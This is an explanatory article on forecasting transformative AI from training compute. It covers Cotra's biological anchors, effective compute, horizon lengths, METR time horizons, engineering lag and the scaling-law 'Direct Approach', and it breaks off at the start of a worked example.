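# How much training compute transformative AI needs, and how long engineering work delays its impact

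## Training compute, transformative AI and the delay before impact

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. To predict when it will arrive, forecasters commonly estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system and compare that with how much AI companies will be able to afford in each coming year. They then add time for the work after training, when engineers have to make the system reliable and fit it into real jobs. These two estimates rest on different kinds of evidence, and a forecast can be sound on one but badly wrong on the other.

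### Training runs and how to count them

Most current AI systems are neural networks, large collections of adjustable numbers that start out random. During a training run, a computer feeds the network examples, compares each output with the right answer, and adjusts the numbers to make outputs for similar examples more accurate. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky gives the example of a million photographs labeled "dog" or "cat". Every adjustment takes arithmetic, and a larger network or a harder task takes more of it.

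Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that a training run carries out. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP per second measures speed instead. A cluster of chips that sustains 10^19 FLOP per second for ten million seconds (about 116 days) completes 10^26 FLOP, and a cluster half as fast would take twice as long. Forecasters write this number as 1e26 and count differences in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. From 1e26 to 1e30 is four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000.

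Raw operations are a poor measure over several years because researchers keep finding algorithms that reach the same performance with fewer operations. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a stated base year. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, uses 2020 as the base year and gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. On that assumption, a run of 1e26 FLOP in 2025 is 1e27 FLOP of effective compute.

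A compute requirement is the effective compute at which a training run would yield transformative AI, so it needs a base year too. Comparing a requirement on the 2020 base with the raw compute of a 2025 run overstates the gap between them, in this illustration by a factor of ten.

Davidson breaks the effective compute of the largest training run into three factors:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

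Because the factors multiply, their yearly growth rates do too. Suppose, using invented figures, that each year software becomes twice as efficient, a dollar buys 1.2 times as many operations and spending rises by half. Effective compute then grows 2 × 1.2 × 1.5 = 3.6-fold a year, or about 0.56 orders of magnitude.

This arithmetic makes the substantial assumption that better algorithms only reduce the compute needed for abilities that enough compute could have produced anyway. Davidson explicitly assumes that some quantity of compute, perhaps an enormous one, would have been enough to train a human-level system with the ideas of 2020, provided that experts had roughly two to five years to experiment with it. If some necessary ability depends on an idea that no amount of 2020-style training could replace, the requirement cannot be expressed in these units.

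### Why forecasters start from compute

Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 draft report set the pattern for this kind of forecast, explained to Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, why she used training compute instead of extrapolating from what AI could do fifty years ago, twenty years ago and today. Her objection to extrapolating from capabilities is that people don't agree on what the vertical axis should measure. She had heard some people say that AI had automated only 0.1% of jobs, so the rest was a thousand years away. Others counted vision, hearing, motor control and language as done and concluded that only a couple of years remained. People can also disagree about the right number of FLOP, but they agree on what they are counting.

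*Pathways to short TAI timelines* argues that transformative AI by 2035 is plausible, partly because AI capabilities have improved as effective compute has grown. This record supports a link between the two, but it does not by itself show how much effective compute AI needs to have transformative effects.

Karnofsky considers the approach the most informative one available, but thinks its weak point is the assumption that computing power is the bottleneck. Training also requires researchers, experiments and, above all, a way for the system to learn by trial and error over a huge number of attempts at the task that matters, and a task such as running a scientific institute can't be attempted a million times.

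How much weight to give the premise is a matter of judgement. In 2023, Habryka moderated *AI Timelines*, a written debate between Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of the research institute Epoch. Erdil gave a 50% chance that, in thirty years, a model like Davidson's would prove to have captured all or most of the relevant considerations. He called that fairly high for such an uncertain field. If the framework proved wrong in important ways, he expected transformative AI to take much longer, because he saw no other clear path to it. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, still lists two key uncertainties in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026): how to measure algorithmic progress, and how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks that AI can automate.

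### What the forecasts are forecasts of

Cotra defines transformative AI by its effect on the world. In her conversation with Filan, she specified this effect as economic growth ten times faster than today's, with the world economy doubling in about two and a half years instead of twenty-five. The definition doesn't specify what the software looks like or whether it is one program or many.

Other forecasters use endpoints that sound similar and differ a good deal:

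- The participants in Habryka's debate gave dates for AI able to replace people in 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Their median waits were 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil.
- Davidson's endpoint is AI that could perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He calls this AGI, for artificial general intelligence.
- The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives a date for an "Automated Coder", a system that could replace the entire coding staff of a project working towards AGI.

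An Automated Coder might exist while lawyers and nurses worked much as before, so we can infer little about world economic growth directly from its arrival date. The choice of endpoint can move a forecast by decades. The same AI Futures document cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median year for AGI was 2047 on one definition and 2116 on another.

All three endpoints describe what AI could do. A job is "automatable" if a system able to do it exists or would be practical to set up, and "automated" once the system is doing it. Cotra made this distinction in the debate when she gave her probability for replacements in remote jobs "regardless of whether we've rolled those drop-in replacements out everywhere".

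Davidson says AI can "readily perform" a task if organisations would find it profitable to do the necessary engineering and rearrange their workflows, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. It can "readily automate" the task only if there is also enough computing power to run a copy for every worker it would replace. Neither phrase requires any organisation to have started this work. His definitions so allow for up to a year of engineering, but his model leaves out the delay between developing AI and deploying it.

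Cotra's forecast has a similar gap. She defines transformative AI by its effect on the world, but she calculates the date when somebody could afford to train a model that would change the world if many copies were in use. She told Filan that this date was a proxy and that the real one could be earlier or later.

### Four moments

It helps to follow one imaginary system. Suppose that a laboratory trains a model able to settle insurance claims.

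1. **The training run ends.** The model exists, but its makers do not yet know all that it can do.
2. **The model shows the capability in a test.** Given several hundred old claims, it settles them about as well as an experienced claims handler.
3. **A dependable system exists.** An insurer can leave ordinary claims to it, because engineers have connected it to the policy records, added checks on payments and built a way of passing odd cases to a person.
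4. **Use is widespread.** Most insurers run such systems, and the work of the industry has changed.

The engineering lag is the time between the second moment and the third. During it, people write and rewrite the model's instructions, train it further on particular tasks, and build the tools, checks and other software around it. Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper call this work "schlep". Diffusion is the spread of a working system through firms and the economy, and it happens between the third moment and the fourth. The two need separate names because diffusion can cause a long delay even when little engineering is needed. In the debate, Erdil expected that even if perfect digital copies of a productive human worker were available, there would be a delay of a few years, and perhaps a decade, because people would not start using them at once. Such copies would need hardly any engineering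 to be useful, so nearly all of that delay is diffusion.

A model can score well on a test and still be unreliable in practice. METR (2026) warns that a model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a certain length can't necessarily be trusted with all shorter tasks. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly where mistakes are serious and hard to spot.

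The step from the first moment to the second is usually short, though a test can understate what a model can do. The result depends partly on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its successive steps, so some apparent limits in capability come from inadequate engineering. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a "scaffolding overhang" on very large programming tasks, in which fairly simple improvements to the scaffold would make existing models considerably more useful than the versions in wide public use.

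Different parts of the economy also reach the moments at different times. Kokotajlo and Cotra agreed that AI laboratories would be using AI engineers well before other firms. Unlike most insurers, a laboratory can put up with a crude tool because its own staff know how to repair it.

### A worked example

Take an invented requirement of 1e32 FLOP and an invented current run of 1e27 FLOP, both in effective compute on the same base year. The gap is five orders of magnitude. The wait, in years, is the gap divided by the yearly growth in orders of magnitude:

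years = log10(requirement ÷ current run) ÷ log10(yearly growth factor)

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the wait is 5 ÷ 1 = 5 years. At 3.6-fold a year, it is 5 ÷ 0.556, or about 9 years. One allowance for engineering work adds a fixed three years to the wait, and the other doubles it. The dates in the table count from 2026.

| | Tenfold growth a year | 3.6-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
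| Training run reaches the requirement | 5 years (2031) | 9 years (2035) |
| With a fixed lag of 3 years | 8 years (2034) | 12 years (2038) |
| With the wait doubled | 10 years (2036) | 18 years (2044) |

The same compute requirement and the same current training run now give dates ten years apart. With a fixed engineering lag, the disagreement about growth shifts the date by four years, the same as with no lag. If engineering instead doubles the wait, the disagreement shifts the date by eight years. Doubling the wait also doubles the effect of errors in the requirement. At the slower growth rate, one extra order of magnitude adds 1.8 years with a fixed lag and 3.6 years if the wait doubles.

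However, doubling the wait is less cautious than adding three years when the wait is under three years. The two rules agree at exactly three years. If compute grows tenfold a year and only one order of magnitude remains, doubling allows just one year for engineering. Forecasters disagree over which kind of rule to use, and Kokotajlo's version in the debate was roughly to "add three years".

The table also holds growth constant, but in Davidson's simplest calculation effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, then by about 0.4 once the largest training run can no longer take a rising share of the world's AI chips. Five orders of magnitude would take about 7 years at the first rate and about 12.5 at the second. The table stops at the third moment, before diffusion. Forecasters also don't know the compute requirement precisely. Cotra told Filan that her model's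 answers spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

### Two meanings of "horizon"

Much of that range comes from what Cotra calls the effective horizon length, which is how long a system must act before one training example shows whether it did well. It is measured in subjective time, roughly the time a person would need for the same experience. A language model predicting the next word gets feedback immediately. In the video game StarCraft, feedback may come after a ten-minute match, and for a hard mathematics problem, after an hour's work.

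Horizon length multiplies the compute needed for training. In the debate, Kokotajlo in effect calculated this compute as the computation per subjective second, times the number of examples, times the subjective seconds in each example. If an example lasts an hour instead of a second and nothing else changes, the compute requirement rises 3,600-fold, or about 3.6 orders of magnitude. In the worked example, that would delay the crossing by 3.6 years at tenfold annual growth and by 6.4 years at 3.6-fold.

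METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to finish tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and run the model on the same tasks. They then fit a curve for the model's chance of success against task length and find the length at which it crosses 50%. For OpenAI's o3, that length was about 110 minutes. The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it is not how long a model can work unattended, and that a model that succeeds typically finishes several times faster than a person.

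The names are easy to confuse. *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, an essay critical of AI forecasts, calls METR's measure "horizon length". AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes Cotra's definition as the earliest discussion of horizons that its writers know of, and notes that her definition differs somewhat from theirs.

A longer horizon length increases the compute needed for training and so pushes the forecast for transformative AI later, while a longer time horizon is a sign that models have improved and so brings the forecast closer. Cotra uses horizon length as an input when she estimates the training requirement from the size of the human brain. The 2025 AI Futures model doesn't use brain size. It sets its requirement by extrapolating METR's time horizons to the level at which its builders think AI could take over the coding.

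## Estimates based on the human brain and evolution

The human brain is the only working example of general intelligence, so it is a natural basis for estimating the compute required. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the computation a brain performs and the computation natural selection used to produce it, then adjusted for the differences between brains and neural networks. She didn't know which biological quantity made the best comparison, so she worked out six, which she called anchors, and gave each a probability of being roughly right. All six are requirements on a 2020 base and, like Davidson's, allow researchers two to five years to experiment with that year's methods.

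### The formula for a brain-sized network

Cotra put 65% of her probability on three anchors that share a formula. She imagined a neural network that does about as much computation as a brain and estimated how much training a network of that size would need:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP the network performs per subjective second, and P is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. K × P^α is the number of training examples the network needs. H is the horizon length, the subjective time each example takes.

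Measuring compute per subjective second accounts for machines that run faster than people. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) quotes Cotra's example of a language model that uses a thousand times as many FLOP per second as the brain but also reads a thousand times faster than a person, so it uses the same number of FLOP per subjective second as the brain.

For F, Cotra started from a central estimate of 1e15 FLOP per second for the brain. She expected an artificial design to be somewhat less efficient, so she raised the figure tenfold, to 1e16.

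To estimate P, Cotra looked at existing networks, which typically perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each output. A network working at human speed would need to produce between one output every ten seconds and ten outputs a second. (People speak about two and a half words a second and react in about a quarter of a second.) Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. Cotra chose about 30, which gives 3e14 parameters. The brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the connections between its neurons, so the network would have very roughly one parameter per synapse.

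K and α describe how the amount of data needed grows with the size of the network. Cotra drew them from theory and experiments, and her worked example uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. With α = 0.8, a network with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as many examples. It also does about ten times as much computation on each example, so training it takes about 63 times as much computation in total.

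She tried the formula on a network, larger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's, that could master an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, 3e9 parameters and a horizon of one hour. The formula gives about 2e25 FLOP, which would cost $200 million at her assumed 1e17 FLOP per dollar. She thought this cost explained why nobody had yet built such a system.

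For H, Cotra considered anything from one subjective second to several years plausible, and divided the possibilities into three ranges:

- short, from 1 second to about 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds
- medium, from 17 minutes to about 12 days, with a median of 8.8 hours
- long, from 12 days to about 32 years, with a median of one year.

The medium-horizon anchor works out as follows with her central values:

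1. The network needs 1,700 × (3e14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5e14 training examples.
2. Each example lasts 8.8 hours, or about 3.2e4 seconds, so training takes 2e19 subjective seconds, which is some 650 billion years of experience.
3. At 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, the total is about 2e35 FLOP.

Cotra gives a median of about 3e34 for this anchor, roughly a seventh of that. She combined whole probability distributions for the terms instead of multiplying their central values, so the two figures need not match. The choice of horizon has a much larger effect than this gap. Changing the horizon from 8.8 hours to 32 seconds divides the answer by a thousand, and changing it to a year multiplies the answer by a thousand.

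### The six anchors and their weights

| Anchor | What the estimate assumes | Median FLOP | Weight | Cotra's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About 1,000 times the computation of one brain from birth to age 32, with very low values then ruled out | 1e28 | 5% | Networks need far more examples than people do, and companies could nearly have afforded such a run already |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% | Learning to predict what comes next may account for most of the cost |
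| Genome | Brain-level computation, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3e33 | 10% | Researchers are unlikely to find so compact a design soon, but the genome may show how much learning needs long feedback |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after hours or days | 3e34 | 30% | Developers can probably shorten a horizon of months by two or three orders of magnitude |
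| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after months or years | 1e38 | 15% | This is the "naive default" if no shortcut works |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% | The network might have to be much larger than a brain, or learn much less efficiently than current ones |
| All of these are too low | More than evolution used | none | 10% | The methods of 2020 might be unable to find a transformative model at any of these scales |

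Cotra based the weights on cumulative probabilities. She put a 90% chance on the evolution anchor's compute or less being enough, and an 80% chance on the long-horizon anchor's compute or less. She then divided the 80% among the five anchors up to and including the long-horizon one. She admitted that this division depended on intuitions that differ from person to person. Even for the 80% figure, she could see how somebody might defend a number close to one third.

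The lifetime anchor starts from the 1e24 FLOP that a brain would do in 1e9 seconds, about 32 years, at 1e15 FLOP per second. That is only ten times the compute DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing program. Cotra raised the median to 1e27 FLOP, partly because AlphaStar had needed the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes of play and was still far from transformative. Infants may also start with knowledge from evolution, such as a sense of what faces look like.

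She then ruled out requirements below AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 1e23 and 1e27. She argued that if a transformative model needed so little compute, some company would already have trained one. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and moved the lifetime median to 1e28. The argument is strong near the bottom of the range, where companies had already trained models. Nearer the top, it depends on a company having recognised the opportunity and spent up to a billion dollars on it, which is much less certain.

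The genome anchor uses the same formula as the neural-network anchors, with a horizon of one to 32 years but only 7.5e8 parameters. Evolution searched over compact genomes that build large brains, and perhaps engineers could do the same. Cotra doubted this because the network would have to perform millions of FLOP per parameter, while existing designs perform 1 to 100. She also noted that researchers had tried and failed to build networks that learn new video games as people do. A mouse's genome is about as long as a human's, so if genome size determined the cost of training, such a network would have cost only a few million dollars.

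The medians run from 1e28 to 1e41, and Epoch AI's *Direct approach* criticises the method for having so many free variables and such a wide range of answers. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* changes the weights and concludes that 2025 to 2040 is the most likely period for transformative AI. However, Scott Alexander points out in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the high and low anchors largely cancel out, so dropping everything except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. The horizon length therefore matters more than the more exotic comparisons, which affect the forecast less than they seem to.

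### Evolution as an upper bound

Cotra reached 1e41 FLOP by multiplying the time since the first neurons by the rate of computation in all nervous systems. Animals have had neurons for about 600 million years, or 1e16 seconds. She assumed that for most of that time the typical ancestor was as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 1e4 FLOP per second. With 1e21 such creatures alive at once, the total is 1e25 FLOP per second, or 1e41 FLOP over 1e16 seconds. The worms dominate the estimate because there are so many of them. The roughly seven billion humans alive today together perform about 7e24 FLOP per second, slightly less than her figure for the worms.

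This is arguably an upper bound because natural selection was not directed at producing human intelligence. Engineers with the same amount of computation could use smaller populations and set clearer tests than survival in the wild, where luck often decides which animals breed. Existing systems already seem to need far less computation than evolution did to reach a given level of ability. On Cotra's figures, AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than one second of evolutionary history. If AI needed as much computation as evolution did, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals.

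Cotra did not treat the bound as certain. She thought a 25% chance that transformative AI would need more compute than evolution used was defensible, but she could not see how anybody would defend 50%. For the part of her forecast where even evolution's compute is not enough, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

One objection is that the calculation counts only nervous systems, while rerunning evolution would also require simulating the animals' environment, including soil, weather, food and predators. Cotra expected running an environment to take much less compute than running the AI inside it. This is plausible for a brain-sized network that writes code or plays a game, but much less plausible for a worm whose nervous system performs 1e4 FLOP per second, because any detailed simulation of the mud around it would take more compute than that. Worms account for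 most of the 1e41 FLOP in the estimate.

A better reply is that engineers don't have to copy nature's environment. OpenAI trained teams of simple agents to play hide-and-seek in a crude simulated space, and the agents developed strategies and counter-strategies that nobody had taught them. But playing hide-and-seek falls far short of general intelligence, and the experiment doesn't show how rich an environment would have to be. Cotra's 90% is conditional on developers having the data and environments they need, so it doesn't cover the risk that these are expensive or impossible to make.

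A second objection is that the estimate based on evolution may be too low because of a selection effect. Only creatures that evolved intelligence can ask how hard it was to evolve, so they will always find that it evolved on their own planet, even if it rarely does elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that only one in a million planets with simple animals ever produces intelligent ones. The inhabitants of that planet would still calculate about 1e41 FLOP, but an engineer who repeated the process would need a million attempts on average, or about 1e47 FLOP.

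Part of the answer is that octopuses and crows can learn new skills, and their ancestors separated from ours long before either line had large brains. People would be here to ask the question even if octopuses were stupid, so the octopus's abilities are unbiased evidence that evolution produces flexible learners fairly readily. This evidence doesn't cover the last step, from clever animals to humans, which happened only once. Engineers can also stop a failing attempt early and train on text and recorded behaviour from people, who have already evolved. These replies suggest that a millionfold correction is too pessimistic, but some correction may still be necessary. Anyone who finds the selection argument persuasive should put more than 10% in the last row of the table.

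### How much long-horizon training is enough

Cotra's argument for long horizons starts from how slowly neural networks learn. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading, yet the model was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. Cotra thought that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and that researchers were unlikely to design by hand a training method that made this possible.

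That left meta-learning, in which ordinary training produces a network with its own, better way of learning. A developer can only tell which of two networks learns better by giving both time to learn something. In evolution, each such comparison took one animal generation, typically months or years, so Cotra used that range as her starting point for the horizon.

She also described several ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward behaviour that they expect to bring good results later, much as adults praise a child for doing homework. Developers can break a long decision into short steps of reasoning and train the model on those steps. Some long-range behaviour may also be so simple that a model can learn it from a few examples, or matter so little that mediocre performance is enough. A match of the video game Dota lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program learned to play it well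 with a horizon of only about two minutes, because its excellent fighting made up for its mediocre strategy.

Real training would mix short and long examples, and the average horizon is very sensitive to the mixture. In one of Cotra's simple models, a fixed share of the examples teaches the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder teaches the next shortest, and so on up to skills that take 32 years. The average horizon is 4.4 years if that share is 20% and 15 minutes if it is 80%.

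In the debate that Habryka moderated, Kokotajlo argued that nearly all of the training could be short-horizon, with a small amount of long-horizon training as a "cherry on top". He suggested 100 trillion examples of predicting the next moment, plus 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds (about 12 days) each. The table compares this mixture with two others that have the same number of short or long examples in total, assuming that a next-moment example lasts one second and that the network performs 1e16 FLOP per subjective second.

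| Training examples | Total subjective seconds | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion of one second, plus 100 million of a million seconds | 2e14 | 2e30 |
| 100 trillion of 8.8 hours | 3e18 | 3e34 |
| 100 trillion of a million seconds | 1e20 | 1e36 |

Kokotajlo's mixture needs about four orders of magnitude less compute than training with a medium horizon throughout, and almost six orders less than training only on 12-day tasks. Only one example in a million is long, but the long examples take up half of the computation. If 1% of the examples had to be long, as in one version of Cotra's pessimistic case, the requirement would rise from 2e30 to about 1e34. Cotra and Kokotajlo therefore disagreed about whether the necessary share of long examples is closer to one in a hundred or one in a million. Kokotajlo had not measured this share, but he claimed that his mixture would probably be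 enough, perhaps after a few years of tinkering.

By the 2023 debate, Cotra largely agreed. She said that language models with short horizons, plus tinkering, now looked like the default way to build transformative AI, whereas in 2020 this had been one possibility among several. She still expected transformative AI to need a larger model and more tinkering than Kokotajlo did, partly because language models were poor at learning new things from the text in front of them and failed too easily on unusual or deliberately misleading inputs. Kokotajlo replied that a large group of AI agents could make progress despite some errors, as long as they noticed and recovered from them.

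Alexander's Astral Codex Ten retrospective uses METR's measurements to test the anchors. AI models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and a growing share of those that take hours, so he considers the anchor based on seconds ruled out. This confuses METR's time horizon with Cotra's horizon length. If Kokotajlo is right, a network trained almost entirely on short examples should be able to do tasks that take hours. METR's results therefore don't rule out the short-horizon anchor, and may even support it, depending on how much of the models' training consisted of long tasks.

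His argument against horizons of years is better. People can divide most projects into tasks that take less than a year, and a laboratory whose employees each left within a year could still do valuable work. This makes the long-horizon anchor look too high, though it doesn't help to choose between horizons of seconds and horizons of days.

### From 2050 to 2040

Cotra turned the requirement into a date by estimating when somebody could afford it. According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. From 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She also expected better algorithms to reduce the requirement, but her estimate of their progress proved much too low. The model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050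 and 78% before 2100. Its median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%, and for 2050 from 50% to 60%. She gave seven reasons for expecting transformative AI sooner, roughly in order of importance:

- She lowered the bar. She had previously imagined a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially in science. She now thought that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest.
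- She thought meta-learning might be unnecessary for AI research, which made short horizons more plausible. Programming offers plenty of training data, and a model could speed up the field without learning unfamiliar skills efficiently.
- She gave separate weight to the possibility that training would cost about as much as scaling up a GPT-style language model to roughly the size of a brain. That implies a horizon of about one second, compared with a median of 32 seconds in her original short-horizon anchor.
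- She accepted that profitable AI would attract more investment in chips and algorithms, and that AI might speed up this research itself. Her original model had simply extended past trends. Davidson was already building a model that included these effects.
- Deep learning had continued to improve with scale for two more years. Her forecast had assumed this, so the news only made her somewhat more confident.
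- Progress on some benchmarks had been notably faster than forecasters predicted.
- She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.

She also had some much weaker reasons, in her view, for expecting it later. Companies had been slower than she expected to turn language models into useful products. New research had shown that the best amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, not to the 0.8 power of that number, as her formula assumed. This finding made it possible to train language models more efficiently, but Cotra had fixed the number of parameters by comparison with the brain, so in her estimate it meant that a network of that size needed more data.

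Cotra's median moved from 2050 to 2040 partly because she changed what she was forecasting. A model that automates AI research is an easier target than one that can do nearly all remote work, so the two medians are not strictly comparable. Cotra thought the time between the two milestones would be short. If AI researchers would otherwise need ten more years to build an automated scientist, and automation made them ten times faster, the remaining work would take one year. This assumes that progress depends mainly on researchers' labour. If the field had to wait for experiments on scarce chips, ten times as much labour would save much less time.

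### Whether a brain is evidence about a different design

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected Cotra's method altogether. He argued that brains and computers work so differently that we can't infer how much computation one needs from how much the other uses. An engineer could not have worked out an aeroplane's fuel consumption by studying a pigeon. He also expected someone to find a new way of building AI before current methods became affordable at Cotra's scale, and he didn't think a steady rate of algorithmic improvement could represent such a discovery. Alexander's review of the dispute paraphrases Yudkowsky's complaint that people keep making estimates from biology and the estimates have never worked.

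Cotra's method does allow for differences in design, and she had some evidence of how large they are. Her adviser Paul Christiano had briefly compared human technologies with their natural counterparts. Machines tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their biological equivalents, and took about 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to manufacture. If AI follows the same pattern, the brain is a useful guide to how much compute AI needs, to within a few orders of magnitude. But nobody knows whether it does, and the comparison covers technologies that engineers had already built, so it doesn't show how efficient an undiscovered design would be.

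Other defenders concede that the method is imprecise. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky explains that he agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting limits on the date. Epoch AI calls training one enormous model an unusually brute-force approach, and so treats the time it would take as a "soft upper bound" on how long transformative AI will take. A better design, if found first, would bring AI sooner. Yudkowsky's expectation of a new approach is therefore a reason to move the forecast earlier, and he did expect AI sooner than Cotra did.

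The bound is soft because the brute-force approach could also fail or be delayed. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains that Cotra saw reasons to think her date was too late and others to think it was too early, and compromised by using it as a central estimate. If the brain is no guide to other designs, the true requirement could also lie above all six anchors, and the method would not set a bound at all.

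In the 2023 debate, Cotra defended the comparison by pointing to its record. She said that nearly all the people who had come closest to predicting when AI would become interesting had used computing power, and she singled out the roboticist Hans Moravec. In her view, people could once reasonably have given even odds that AI would stay unimpressive without some deep insight, however much computation it had, but later events should have moved them strongly towards the compute-based view.

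Alexander reaches a similar conclusion in 2026. No new approach of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared, and AI has continued to improve fairly predictably as compute has grown. Yudkowsky was still right that 2050 was too late, because the existing approach produced results sooner than Cotra had forecast. This record supports her decision to forecast from compute. It gives much less support to her use of the brain to estimate how much compute is needed, because a forecaster could have predicted the same steady improvement from the trend in computing power without estimating the brain's FLOP. Nobody has yet trained a system that both sides accept as transformative, so the 3e34 FLOP estimate remains untested.

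## Estimates from the scaling laws of language models

Forecasters can also estimate a compute requirement from the scaling laws of language models, without comparing the models to brains. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed one such method, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. They estimated how much training compute a model would need before an expert could read a scientific paper's worth of its text and still be unsure whether a person had written it. They assumed that a model that passed this test would be at least as competent as the people it imitated. The method needs fewer guesses than Cotra's six anchors, but it extrapolates a curve far beyond the models that researchers used to fit it.

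### The scaling law for loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a better model would have a lower loss.

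In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The term A/N^α shrinks as the model grows, and B/D^β shrinks as it is trained on more text. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Human writing is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model of it would sometimes give the next token a low probability.

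The formula is usually called the Chinchilla scaling law, after a 70-billion-parameter model that the DeepMind team trained based on their findings. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 20 per parameter. For this model, the original fit gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.09 + 0.14 = 1.92. The last two terms, about 0.23 in total, are excess loss, which comes from the model's shortcomings rather than the unpredictability of text.

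### From excess loss to a length of text

An ideal judge would know exactly how likely a person is to write each token, and how likely the model is. The judge starts with even odds on who wrote a text. If a person would write the next token with probability 0.2 and the model with probability 0.1, the odds in favour of a human author double. Each token multiplies the odds by the ratio of its two probabilities, so the logarithms of the ratios add up.

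When a person wrote the text, the logarithm grows on average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence with each token. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It equals the model's loss minus the irreducible loss E, provided that E really is the unpredictability of human text. The excess loss is therefore the judge's average evidence per token.

Suppose the judge stops at 90% confidence, when the odds reach 9 to 1 in either direction. That takes ln 9 ≈ 2.2 units of evidence. The judge will stop on the right side 90% of the time and on the wrong side 10% of the time, so the average net evidence is 0.8 × 2.2 ≈ 1.76, and

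tokens needed by an ideal judge ≈ 1.76 ÷ excess loss

With Chinchilla's excess loss of 0.23, an ideal judge needs about eight tokens to identify the model's writing. No person could do this from half a sentence, because people don't know the exact probabilities. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore divide the evidence from each token by a "human slowdown factor". A judge with a slowdown of 50 needs 50 times as much text as the ideal judge, or about 390 tokens for Chinchilla. They show that a judge who notices only one fiftieth of the relevant evidence would need the same amount of text on average.

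A model's k-performance is the length of text a human judge needs to tell its output from a person's. In Epoch AI's chess example, a grandmaster needs 250 moves to distinguish a program's play from another grandmaster's. Most games end sooner, so the program is probably about as good as a grandmaster or better. For scientific research, Epoch AI used the length of an average paper, about 5,600 tokens, as a guide to the length required. Once the forecaster has chosen a length and a slowdown, the formula gives the excess loss a model must reach, and the scaling law gives the compute needed to reach it.

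Nobody had measured the slowdown when the method appeared. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment in which volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure of its source, with rewards for speed and for accurate confidence. Epoch instead polled its own staff and got a median estimate of 53. Barnett also suggested inferring the slowdown from existing models. For example, someone who thought Chinchilla could stay coherent for the length of a tweet, but not a short blog post, would conclude that the slowdown was at least 10 but less than 50.

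A single constant may also be the wrong way to model human judges. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, pointed out that judges could learn how slow they were and correct for it. He thought it more likely that people sometimes count evidence towards the wrong side. He was still fairly comfortable with the simplification and recommended publishing the work.

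### A worked example with two fits

Take a paper of 5,600 tokens and a slowdown of 50.

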